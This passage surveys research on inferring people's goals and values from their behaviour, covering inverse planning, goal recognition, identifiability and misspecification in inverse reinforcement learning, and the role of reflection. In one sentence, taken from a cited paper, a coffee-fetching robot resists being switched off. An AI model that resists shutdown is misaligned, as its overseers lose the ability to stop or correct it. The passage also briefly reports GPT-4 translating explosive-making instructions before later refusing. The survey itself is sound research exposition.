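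An observer who models an agent as a short-sighted planner can infer what it wants even when its plan fails. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door without realising that it should have collected two other keys, and can no longer reach the gem. Suppose that an agent who foresees the consequences would make this move with probability 0.01 if it wants the blue gem, and 0.1 if it wants either of two other gems. An observer who began with equal odds would then put the blue gem at 5%. If a short-sighted agent who wants the blue gem would open the door half the time, and the other probabilities stay the same, the observer would put it at 71%. The same reasoning would help infer the preferences of Russell's chess player.

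### How well the search works

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with a flat Bayesian method in four settings: a taxi, the maze, a game of spelling words with lettered blocks, and a simulation of attacks on computer servers. The table gives the share of cases in which each program ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and the average computing time per step.

| Setting | Goals | Possible states | Accuracy: plan search | Accuracy: flat method | Seconds: plan search | Seconds: flat method |
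|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | About 10⁵ | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Block words | 5 | About 10⁵ | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Server attacks | 20 | About 10³⁰ | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

The plan search was about 15 to 180 times faster than the flat method in the three larger settings, and about 16 times slower in the small one. The flat method's accuracy of 33% with three goals and 5% with 20 was no better than guessing, because it ran out of computing time before finding useful values. When the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by telling it in advance which states the agent would visit, it scored 86%, 80%, 96% and 100%, better than the plan search in every setting. Halfway through the record, though, the plan search was still ahead in three of the four. The main advantage of the plan search is therefore that it reaches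 an answer early and works in settings too large for the flat method.

The agents were again programs, some of which planned exactly as the search assumed. The researchers also had five people produce 30 records each in two of the settings, the maze and the word game. On these records, the plan search ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in the word game, so it didn't depend on agents programmed to plan the way it assumed.

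A small comparison with human observers suggests why the planning model matters. Eight people watched ten records from the maze, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans, and estimated the agent's goal as it moved. Their estimates correlated at 0.89 with those of the plan search and at 0.51 with those of the flat method, even though the flat method had advance information. In one record, the agent first headed in a direction that suggested the yellow gem, then turned back for another key. The estimates from people and the plan search shifted to the blue gem, but those from the flat method still favored yellow because softmax makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its last few moves by accident.

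Russell told Gordon that the work was a step towards inverting the process by which people turn preferences into behaviour. It covers only part of that process. The search can infer that someone picked up a key to get a gem, but it does not explain why they want the gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they treat goals as final, although real goals usually serve further goals, and that they consider only a short list of possible goals.

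### Goals that aren't on a list

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes that most methods for inferring a person's goal still start from a fixed list. One alternative is to generate possible goals from the person's progress. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* with the word game, where the goal could now be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell.

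Their program treats a partly built word as a subgoal and proposes words that would complete it. If someone puts "i" on top of "nk", it might propose "pink". It then tests each proposal against a planning model. If the person next puts "t" on top of the unused "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would have no reason to cover the letter they needed. There are between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the blocks, but the program can work with as few as two at a time.

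The researchers compared the program's guesses with those of 100 people. On a measure of overlap where 1 means identical guesses, the program scored 0.33 to 0.36. A method that considered every word scored 0.31, and one that proposed words without testing them scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, but the program also made some of the same mistakes as people. In one game, the player's early moves only cleared blocks out of the way, but they looked like steps in spelling "atom" or "custom". Both the program and the people kept guessing those words after the moves had given reason to doubt them.

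In a word game, a dictionary lists every possible goal. For tasks without such a list, robotics researchers have used an AI model that can interpret video and write code. The model proposes what a demonstrator is trying to do by writing several short programs, each describing possible goals, subgoals and constraints. One program might specify that the largest triangle goes in the top right corner and all the others in the bottom left. A planner works out which courses of action would satisfy each program, and the system scores the program by how probable it makes the demonstration. The system then returns the scores to the AI model, which uses them to write better programs.

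The scoring favours specific descriptions. Suppose 20 plans would satisfy "move a purple object", but only two would satisfy "move the purple circle to the top right", and a demonstration fits both descriptions. If all plans that satisfy a description are equally likely, one such demonstration multiplies the odds of the specific description over the vague one by ten, and three multiply them by 1,000.

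On 25 of the simpler simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 59% of new situations after three demonstrations, compared with 22% when the AI model wrote programs without the planner's scores. On ten tasks with more complicated rules, the figures were 24% and 14%. With a real robot arm, the system inferred the right task from a single demonstration in three cases out of four. After three demonstrations, it achieved the demonstrator's aim in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores. The system therefore did worse when it relied on the AI model's general knowledge without checking the programs against how someone would plan.

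### Scoring nested tasks

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* gives the observer an explicit hierarchy of tasks, unlike the other goal-inference methods covered so far. This is the method that can keep soup as a possible goal after a cook opens the wrong drawer. Its designers describe the ways to break each task into smaller ones, and what each action requires and changes. Making soup, for example, breaks down into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. A planner builds complete plans from these descriptions as the observer needs them.

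The method assumes that a person first breaks the task down, choosing by softmax among the ways to do each part, and then carries out the steps in any order the task allows. It also assumes that the observer sees some of these steps without knowing how many are left. As in Cundy and Filan's model, many different sets of hidden choices could produce the same record. For each goal, the program compares the best plan that fits the record with the best plan overall, instead of summing over all of these sets.

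Suppose the best plan for soup has six steps, but the shortest soup plan that fits the observed actions has nine. The best plan for pasta has ten steps and fits the actions. An older method that looks for the shortest fitting plan would choose soup. But someone making soup would have taken three more steps than necessary, while someone making pasta would have taken no extra steps. In a simplified version of the score, this favours pasta by a factor of e³, or about 20 to 1.

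A drawback of using only two plans is that the method ignores how many equally good plans a goal has. In the earlier example of the distant meeting, driving was one of ten good plans, so a flat model gave it a probability of 0.1. Under this method, the best plan that involves driving is as good as the best plan overall, so driving gets the same score as if it were the only way to get there.

The researchers tested the program on simulated cooking, with more than 1,000 possible meals. The program selected up to five of these as candidates, then ranked them. The older method gave a single answer.

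| Share of actions seen | True meal ranked first | Older method correct | True meal among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 22.3% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% | 72.9% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.5% | 100% |

The new method was better early on and worse later. Its designers attribute the worse performance to the simulated cooks, who always followed the most efficient plan, as the older method assumes. Real cooks don't always do this, so the test can't show which method would work better with them. The new method was also slower, taking 23.9 seconds per case compared with 5.1 for the older one.

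The experiments did not test whether the method tolerates stray actions, because the researchers had no planner that could insert such actions into a plan. They proved that the method would keep the right goal if it had such a planner. They also showed that when a single stray action, putting milk in a pan, was added to a record of someone making spaghetti carbonara, the older method wrongly concluded that the person was also making vanilla pudding.

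### A goal or a reward function?

Most of these methods recover a goal, which is a reward function that gives points for one outcome and none for anything else. An observer who knows only that a student's goal is to pass an exam can't tell how much sleep the student would give up for it, or whether the student would rather have an apprenticeship. To learn these trade-offs, the observer needs a reward function that also assigns values to other outcomes.

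| Method | What it recovers | Where the possibilities come from |
|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Filan, taxi world | A reward function, apart from the parts the observer already knows | All sets of up to five free squares |
| Cundy and Filan, Wikispeedia | A goal | The target and one alternative |
| Sequential inverse plan search | A goal | A list of 3 to 20 |
| Its open-ended successor | A goal | A dictionary |
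| Programs written by an AI model | A description of the task, with subgoals and constraints | The AI model's proposals |
| Hierarchical goal recognition | A goal | A list of more than 1,000 meals in the cooking test |

Even in the taxi world there is very little to infer, since each unknown square deducts either 1 point or nothing. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) recovers more detailed reward functions from behaviour that switches between purposes. They assume that at each step an agent acts by softmax on one of a few reward functions, which they call intentions. A small neural network estimates from the record which intention is active. The program alternates between improving these estimates and refitting each intention's reward function to the steps that seem to belong to it.

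They used it on the movements of ten thirsty mice, which explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours and could drink at one place, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, the program found one that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance, and one that looked like exploration. It also predicted held-out movements better than an earlier method, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 compared with −0.73. This comparison may overstate the program's advantage, because the network's input at each step, as the paper describes it, includes the action the program is supposed to predict.

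In recordings of people controlling a robot arm, the program found four phases: approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and doing nothing. Each phase has its own reward function, so grasping looks like something the operator valued for its own sake. The network can learn that carrying usually follows grasping, but the model does not represent that the operator grasped the object in order to carry it.

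## Testing how far a wrong planning model distorts the result

An inferred reward function can be wrong even when it fits the recorded actions perfectly. One reason is a lack of identifiability, where several reward functions fit equally well under the right planning model and more data of the same kind won't separate them. Another is misspecification, where the planning model is wrong and the observer can become very confident of a false answer.

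The familiar-route example had both problems: the flat model was misspecified, while the richer one could hardly distinguish enjoyment from habit.

### Two students who behave alike

Suppose a student can start work now, which is worth 8 to them, or take a one-year course and then a better job. A reward that is a year away counts for 0.9 of its full value. This multiplier is the discount rate. Here are two reward functions the student might have:

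| Student | Reward from the course | Reward from the job | Value of enrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the job | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Loves the course, dreads the job | 36 | −30 | 36 − 0.9 × 30 = 9 |

Both students prefer enrolling by the same margin, so their softmax probability of enrolling is the same for any β. An observer could not tell them apart from any number of such choices, even though one student values the course itself and the other is taking it as a means to something else.

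The second row comes from a general recipe called potential shaping, which Rawat and Rust describe in their survey. Take any reward function, attach any number h to each state, and compute:

New reward = old reward + discount rate × h(next state) − h(current state)

If the next state depends on chance, the formula uses the average of h. In the example, h is 40 while the student is on the course and 0 otherwise. Entering the course therefore adds 36 and leaving it for the job subtracts 40, but the student behaves exactly as before.

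An extreme case is to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. With β at 1, this always fits the behavior perfectly, and it makes every action worth exactly its immediate reward. A nested plan then looks like a long series of actions the person wanted for their own sake.

The ambiguity arises partly because the reward function has more unknown values than behaviour can determine. With 25 states and four actions, it has 100 unknown values, but softmax behaviour supplies only 75 independent numbers, three per state. Economists often supply the missing values by assuming that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because the model fits just as well when the anchor is wrong. This problem did not arise in the taxi world because the observer already knew nearly all of the reward function.

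Reward functions that fit equally well can lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose only half of the graduates now get the job, and the rest get nothing. Enrolling is then worth 4.5 to the student who wants the job, so that student would start work instead. It is worth 36 − 13.5 = 22.5 to the student who loves the course, so that student would still enrol. Economists infer preferences largely to make such predictions, for example about how Danes would respond to a lower tax on new cars.

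### When the planner is unknown too

So far the observer has known how the students plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

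Suppose a student can read course notes or watch television each evening, and always reads. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for reading | Reward for television |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Reads out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

A machine that assumed the first pair was correct would help the student find time to read. If it assumed the second, it would hide the notes, and if it assumed the third, it would have no reason to do either. The habitual reader would read just as much with any other rewards, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

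The planner in the first row considers only immediate rewards. For Russell's author, the matching reward function would give a point for every keystroke the author actually makes. Together, the planner and reward function would explain the whole essay, even though the reward function doesn't refer to it.

Observing a person in many environments can remove much of the ambiguity about their preferences if they are known to choose optimally. If how they plan is unknown, ambiguity remains, because a model that reverses both the planner and the rewards predicts the same actions as the correct model in every environment.

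### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When several theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails when inferring human preferences from actions.

1. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
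2. The three odd pairs need only a few instructions beyond that program. "Do this, whatever the rewards" is one example. They are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. A realistic pair also has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and what biases cause them. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to make it longer.
4. Reversing both parts of the realistic pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the realistic one.

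The argument depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is written as the single character "0", but they would have to know the right pair already.

An observer could rule out perverse planning by assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs some assumption of this kind, which they call normative, and that it can't come from the behaviour alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

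Ruling out perverse planners is the easy part. The observer still has to decide whether a particular late night was a lapse or a choice. Theories in which people make the best use of limited computation might help, because they predict which mistakes people will make. In 2017, Armstrong and Mindermann thought such theories would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. The experiments on subgoals by Correa and colleagues have since begun to apply them, at least for small maps.

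### A robot that turns on the radio

An example from AI alignment research shows what an observer could gain by looking inside the planner. A robot has to move block A into storage. The top level of its plan issues the command to grip A. A lower level determines that block B is in the way and must be moved first. The robot turns on a radio, grips B and moves it, then grips A and puts it away.

Everything except the radio makes sense as a way to store block A. From outside, an observer can't tell whether the radio was a mistake or something the robot wanted. Two different programs for the level that grips B would produce the same behaviour:

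| Program | Goal | What it expects the radio to do |
|---|---|---|
| First | B is gripped | Get B gripped |
| Second | B is gripped, and there is enjoyment | Produce enjoyment |

The first program has a false belief, perhaps because vibrations from a radio once shook a block loose. It tries the radio, finds that B still isn't gripped, and uses the gripper. The second program makes no mistake, but it has a goal that the top level never gave it.

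The same question arises for a student who puts on music before revising. They may think it helps them concentrate, or they may just like it. The observer could ask what they expect the music to do, or tell them that it doesn't help and see whether they stop. Evidence about what people expect from each step can separate explanations that fit the same recorded actions, which is the best argument for bringing in cognitive science.

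Such evidence still needs interpreting. Calling a variable "enjoyment" doesn't make the robot enjoy anything. Even if the lower level does want music, it isn't obvious that the robot as a whole does. The lower level might be like an employee who follows a manager's instructions but has tastes of their own. If another part of the robot reviewed its programs and kept recommending deleting the enjoyment goal, that would be a reason to say the robot only wants to store the block. Otherwise, there may be several equally good answers about what the robot wants.

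The same goes for people. A detailed model of the student's mind might show that the student wants to revise, also wants music, and feels some regret about the music. The observer would still have to decide how much weight the regret deserves.

### Which errors a planning model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a nearly correct planning model still let an observer infer the right preferences. They assume the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the planning model were true. The model is robust to an error if every reward function found this way is close enough to the real one.

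They use two standards for "close enough". The stricter one requires the inferred reward function to rank every possible policy in the same order as the real one. The looser one requires only that both functions rank the same policies as best.

A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors by either standard. By the stricter standard, the only error softmax tolerates is a wrong β, which scales all the inferred values by the same factor and so preserves their order. With little data, though, β still matters a great deal, as it did for the detours in the warehouse. By the looser standard, softmax tolerates any process that gives every action some chance of being chosen and makes the best action the most likely one.

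That last result often doesn't apply to nested planners, because it requires the best action to be the most likely one. The driver who never considers the short route takes the longer one every time, and Alice puts off her paper on eight days out of nine.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong beliefs

Skalse and Abate also found that almost no planning model is robust to a wrong discount rate. The example of the two students shows why. Suppose they both discount at 0.9 a year, but the observer assumes 0.95. They behave identically, so the observer has to infer the same reward function for both. At 0.95, enrolling is worth 9.5 to the student who wants the job and 36 − 28.5 = 7.5 to the one who loves the course. Starting work is worth 8, so by the observer's calculation the first should enrol and the second should start work. No single reward function can fit both choices, so the observer must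 be wrong about at least one of the students.

The same is true of beliefs about what actions do. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where someone who tries to step right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these landings, and another takes away 1 point for landing directly to the right but gives 2 for each diagonal. A step to the right averages 1 point under both, so someone who expects to slip is equally willing to step right under either. An observer who thinks the ground is firm would think the step earns 1 point under the first and loses 1 under the second.

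In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct answer. To check this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart, meaning they are more or less unrelated.

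No planning model of the usual kinds can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount rate or in the beliefs. The proof for the discount rate covers models with a constant rate, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether something similar holds for hyperbolic discounting.

A third theorem concerns small errors in the predicted probabilities themselves. Under softmax and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, two people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. If β is 1 and two options differ in value by 0.01, a person picks the option they prefer 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks that same option 49.75% of the time. An observer would need roughly 160,000 choices to tell the two people apart with much confidence.

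This theorem is less alarming than the other two. The mistake is the largest possible under the distance measure, but a person who chooses like this barely cares which option they get, whereas the two students care a great deal.

### Why long plans suffer most

Small errors in either assumption compound over the length of a plan. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a reward one year away counts for 1.2 times as much as it does with a factor of 0.8. The ratio is 2.0 for a reward four years away and 5.6 for one ten years away. Economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so an observer could easily be wrong by this much.

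Errors about a person's beliefs compound in the same way. Suppose a student has to pass ten stages to finish a degree. If they think their chance of passing each stage is 0.95, they expect to finish with probability 0.60, but if they think it is 0.9, that probability falls to 0.35. An observer who misjudges the student's estimate for each stage by 0.05 here is wrong by a factor of 1.7 about how likely the student thinks they are to finish.

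The following table shows how this affects an inference. A student gives up 5 units of reward today to start a four-year degree with a single payoff at the end. Each figure is the smallest payoff that would make the degree worthwhile.

| Discount rate per year | Chance of passing each stage: 0.95 | Chance of passing each stage: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 35 |

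An observer who knew the student's decision but not their patience or confidence could misjudge the minimum by a factor of more than three.

### How much the worst cases matter

Skalse and Abate's theorems concern guarantees, which a single pair of reward functions can break. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest asking instead how likely a large error is. If the true reward function probably belongs to some set of plausible ones, and the observer searches only that set, the planning model only needs to be robust within that set.

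The two students show how much this can help. Suppose the real discount rate is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. To reverse the ranking of the two options, the second student would have to value the course at more than 99 and the job at less than −100. Those values are much less plausible than a job worth 8, so an observer with reasonable expectations about what students value would not get the ranking wrong.

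But the protection weakens as the plan gets longer. If the job comes four years after enrolment instead of one, and enrolling is still worth 9, the student needs to value the course at only 31 for the ranking to reverse. At ten years the figure is 18, about twice the value of the whole plan. A student could plausibly love university that much and dread what follows, so the worst cases are less far-fetched for long plans than they look in a three-state example.

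Skalse and Abate point out that under the stronger assumption that the person gets a reward from only one step, the discount rate no longer affects which policy is best, so a wrong rate does no harm. Most of the goal-inference programs described earlier make a similar assumption. In a nested plan, however, this means assuming that every step except the last is only a means, so an observer can't use it to find out whether the student likes the course.

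Varied environments help more here than they did against the perverse planner. Once the observer knows roughly how the student plans, a change in circumstances can distinguish reward functions that previously fit equally well. When only half the graduates get the job, one of the two students stops enrolling. A fall in hiring or a rise in fees would provide the same kind of evidence without an experiment. But most people choose a degree only once, so the observer would have to compare different students and assume that they have similar preferences.

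It also helps to find occasions when the person's goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who we can safely assume want to win the game. Because the researchers knew the reward, they could use the direction of each serve to infer what the servers believed about their chances. An observer might likewise use games or paid tasks to learn how confident or short-sighted a student is, then use that to interpret how the student studies, if the student plans similarly in both.

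### Combining people who know different things

Another approach assumes a limit on how much reward people lose through their mistakes, without specifying how they make them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply it to several people who share a reward function but are all imperfect. For each person, the observer sets the largest loss they could have compared with the best policy. The method then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone's loss stays within their limit.

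Adding a person cannot enlarge this set. The set is sure to shrink if the new person does things nobody else did and has a low enough limit.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcut portals. Each simulated person knew about only one portal. The score was the loss that the inferred reward function would assign to the best policy, which uses all the portals, so zero is ideal.

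| Method | One person | 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy is a standard method with a planning model much like softmax. It tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, so its error is about as large with 20 people who each miss 19 shortcuts as with one such person. Kim and colleagues' method treats each person as a separate constraint, and the 20 constraints together allow only a small error.

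The limits on people's losses are the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown. The method can discard the true reward function if a limit is too low, and it accepts almost every reward function if the limit is too high. A reward function that gives every action the same reward always passes, since nobody can do badly under it, so the method needs another rule for choosing among the reward functions that pass. Kim and colleagues choose the one that most favours the observed people over some policy known to be much worse.

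### Refit, and keep what survives

An observer can treat rival planning models in a similar spirit. The logic differs slightly, because all the constraints in Kim and colleagues' method are supposed to be true, whereas at most one of several rival models is. A conclusion about the person is therefore safe only if it holds under every model that remains credible. The check could go like this:

1. Write down the conclusions that would affect what the machine does, such as "this student would skip the course if they could have the job without it". The exact reward function usually doesn't matter.
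2. Choose planning models that disagree about something important. For a nested plan, these should include a flat model, one with options, one in which the person may have overlooked the alternatives, and one with hyperbolic discounting.
3. Give each model a range of discount rates and beliefs instead of a single best guess.
4. Refit each version, and keep all the reward functions that fit about equally well. Keeping only the best one hides the ambiguity between the two students.
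5. Drop a model if it predicts new behaviour badly, but judge it mainly on the decisive moments, since the 99 dull days can favour the wrong model.
6. Keep a conclusion only if it holds in every version that is left.

In the four-year degree example, if the payoff is the student's only reason to enrol, it must be worth at least 10, twice what they gave up, under all six combinations of patience and confidence in the table. We can't conclude that it must be worth at least 20, because a patient and confident student would enrol for less.

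If the observer also considers reward functions in which the student enjoys the course, even the first conclusion fails, because someone who likes studying enough would enrol even if it led to no payoff. The observer can then conclude only that the student prefers the course and whatever follows it to starting work. Even that no longer follows if the observer also includes a planning model in which the student never thought of starting work.

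Each failure depends on something the observer could find out. The claim about 20 depends on how patient the student is and how confident they are of passing. The next two depend on whether the student enjoys the course and whether they considered the alternative, and a short conversation might settle both.

The check can't detect a mistake that all the models share. If they all assume that the student's preferences stay the same for four years, a conclusion can stay the same after every refit and still be false. Including at least one model that the observer finds implausible can therefore be worthwhile, provided it differs from the others in more than its parameters.

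## Separating ends from means, with the person's help

Someone who does dull work only for its result will stop when they can get the result without it. Steinhardt and Evans imply this test in their example of the person who spends 99 days on a boring task. A program that has learned only that the person does boring tasks will keep predicting them even after a shortcut to the goal appears, and it will be wrong if the person never liked the work.

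The test separates the two students who enrol with the same probability for opposite reasons. Suppose an employer offers each of them the better job today, without the course. The student who wants the job values this offer at 10 and enrolling at 9, so they would probably accept. The student who loves the course and dreads the job values the offer at −30 and would refuse. An observer could learn more from one response to such an offer than from any number of ordinary enrolment decisions.

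### Guaranteeing the result

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a formal version of the test. An agent acts to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different action would make that action just as good for the agent. People water their plants to make them grow, and would have no reason to water them if the plants were certain to grow anyway. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money also destroys a neighbour's car, but the car's destruction fails the test because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

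An outcome that passes the test may still be a means to something else. In another of their examples, a robot fetches coffee by getting beans, working the espresso machine and resisting attempts to switch it off. All of these steps pass, because the robot would skip any of them if its result were going to happen anyway. An observer therefore has to repeat the test further up the plan, asking whether the student would still study if they were sure to pass, whether they would still want the pass if they already had the internship, and whether they would still want the internship if they already had the salary. An outcome is an end if the person would still want it after getting everything it leads to.

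People often act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues describe someone who gives to charity to help people, to look good to friends and to get a tax deduction, and who wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. Suppose each is worth 3 to her and the donation costs her 4. If she could look good without donating, the other two reasons would still be worth 6, so she would still give. An observer who tested the reasons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. She stops only when the observer guarantees two of the outcomes, because the remaining reason is worth only 3. The full definition therefore looks for combinations of outcomes that would change the decision if guaranteed, where every outcome in the combination is needed to change it. Three possible reasons give seven combinations to try, and ten give 1,023.

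In principle, an observer can run the test without knowing the agent's beliefs or rewards. Researchers trained a program to play a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the program's character, the character ran past it to the end, so the coin alone didn't explain why it went there. A program trained with the coin in varied places stopped heading for the end when it could get the coin nearby.

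Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural test gives the right answer if the agent acts optimally after every such change, and changes its behaviour only when doing so makes it better off. People don't meet these conditions. A student who already has the internship may go on reading course notes out of habit. Another who loves reading them may stop because the internship starts on Monday.

Guaranteeing an outcome can also change other things that affect the choice. GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused after the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. It is more likely that naming the explosive changed how the model treated the request. Similarly, an employer who offers a job without the degree also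 gives the student a reason to think that the degree matters less than they thought.

### Bob, who would go on smoking

Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case, a long-term smoker named Bob who would go on smoking even if a treatment could make anyone quit. He would also smoke in many other imagined situations, so by the shortcut test he appears to want smoking for itself. They don't think this shows that he values it. They would expect an assistant program not to offer him cigarettes at random moments, and they don't consider this paternalism, because the program wouldn't be imposing anyone else's values on him.

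They suggest that Bob may be in denial about the health effects, or may expect to start again whatever he does. In either case his beliefs explain the smoking. If he thinks he will relapse, for example, he doesn't see the treatment as a shortcut to anything. An observer could test this explanation by correcting his beliefs.

Addiction is harder to detect because it could keep Bob smoking even when his beliefs are accurate. The theory that he values smoking would then predict his behaviour in a wide range of situations. According to Steinhardt and Evans, standard IRL wouldn't find his true values even with unlimited data from random situations. People judge such cases using their experience of addiction and their insight into one another, which are hard to write down as model assumptions. Such an assumption would be an example of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say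 an observer needs.

One could reply that Bob does want to smoke but wishes he didn't. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls preferences about one's own preferences "meta-preferences". On this view, the observer is right that Bob likes cigarettes but has missed his preference about being a smoker. An assistant still needs to know which preference should prevail before deciding whether to offer the cigarette.

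The problem extends well beyond drugs. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan observe that many people seem to regret the time they spend on online platforms. They argue that badly aligned business incentives only partly explain this. The platforms also assume that what users do shows what they want, so even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could make the same mistake.

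### Choices after reflection

Several authors have proposed trusting the choices people make after enough reflection. Steinhardt and Evans start from the premise that a decision tends to fit someone's values better when they have put more time or effort into it, for instance by consulting experts or trying out the options. A machine would then try to predict what Bob would choose under those conditions, rather than what he chooses after a bad day at work. Steinhardt and Evans think it is still difficult to turn this into a practical and safe algorithm.

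The proposal would also help when people never noticed an alternative. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. The student who never thought of an apprenticeship has revealed a preference for the degree, but their considered preference could be for either.

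However, someone has to specify what counts as good reflection. The usual conditions are full information, careful reasoning, plenty of time and no pressure. *Recognising the importance of preference change* points out that these conditions are meta-preferences. Whether Bob or the machine's designers choose them, the choice relies on some of the chooser's own preferences to decide which of Bob's later preferences will count.

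The answer also depends on when the person reflects. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by how much the person would still endorse it, given their preferences at the end. A student might regret a degree in the second year, be glad of it at graduation and regret it again ten years later. Anyone using the measure would have to choose among these moments, decide how to elicit the judgement, and specify which parts of the past to treat as open to revision.

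Economists have studied what reflection does to simpler choices. In one problem used by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a single random draw determines what each of two lotteries would pay, in euros:

| Chance of this result | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Lottery B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying 30, but A has a 42% chance of paying 9 and B only a 38% chance. Anyone who cares only about the amounts and their probabilities should take A. In an earlier experiment with smaller payoffs, 42% of 90 people took B. They may have wanted to avoid the outcome in the last column, where someone who took A gets nothing and sees that B would have paid 30.

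If taking B is a mistake, people should change their minds on reflection. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which general rules of choice they wanted to follow, then let them reconsider when their choices conflicted with those rules. Many revised their choices to fit the rules.

Herweg and colleagues changed the procedure and got a different result. The earlier experiment had presented sensible rules alongside implausible ones, which may have made the sensible rules more attractive, and had offered revisions only to people who endorsed a rule and then broke it. Herweg's group left out the implausible rules, used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the sensible ones, and let everyone revise everything. About 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that the person kept breaking the rule and didn't endorse it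 in the end. The rest were mistakes that people corrected. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for three of the four rules, all except the one that favours lottery A.

Even in these choices about small sums of money, the results depended on how the researchers set up the reflection. Someone designing the reflection for a decision about smoking or a career has many more ways to influence the outcome.

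Reflection may create preferences as well as reveal them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through a dialogue about what they want an AI system to do. The paper assumes that people in a new situation often form their preferences by reflecting. If so, the model's questions would influence the preferences they are meant to reveal.

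### From screenshots to strivings

Sapkota and colleagues have made the most direct attempt so far to infer life goals from events on a screen, and they ask the person for help both before and after the inference. Their program, Tempo, infers strivings, a term the psychologist Robert Emmons introduced in 1986 for pursuits that a person keeps returning to across many activities. A striving can't be completed, so passing an exam is a project, while becoming a good engineer could be a striving.

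Tempo takes screenshots and builds a hierarchy with four levels:

1. Operations are single events on the screen, such as browsing search results for classical music. An AI model transcribes the screenshots and extracts the operations.
2. Actions are sequences of operations with one intent. A language model starts a new action when the intent changes, not when the application does. Messaging a friend about football, searching for news of a player's retirement and reading his biography count as one action.
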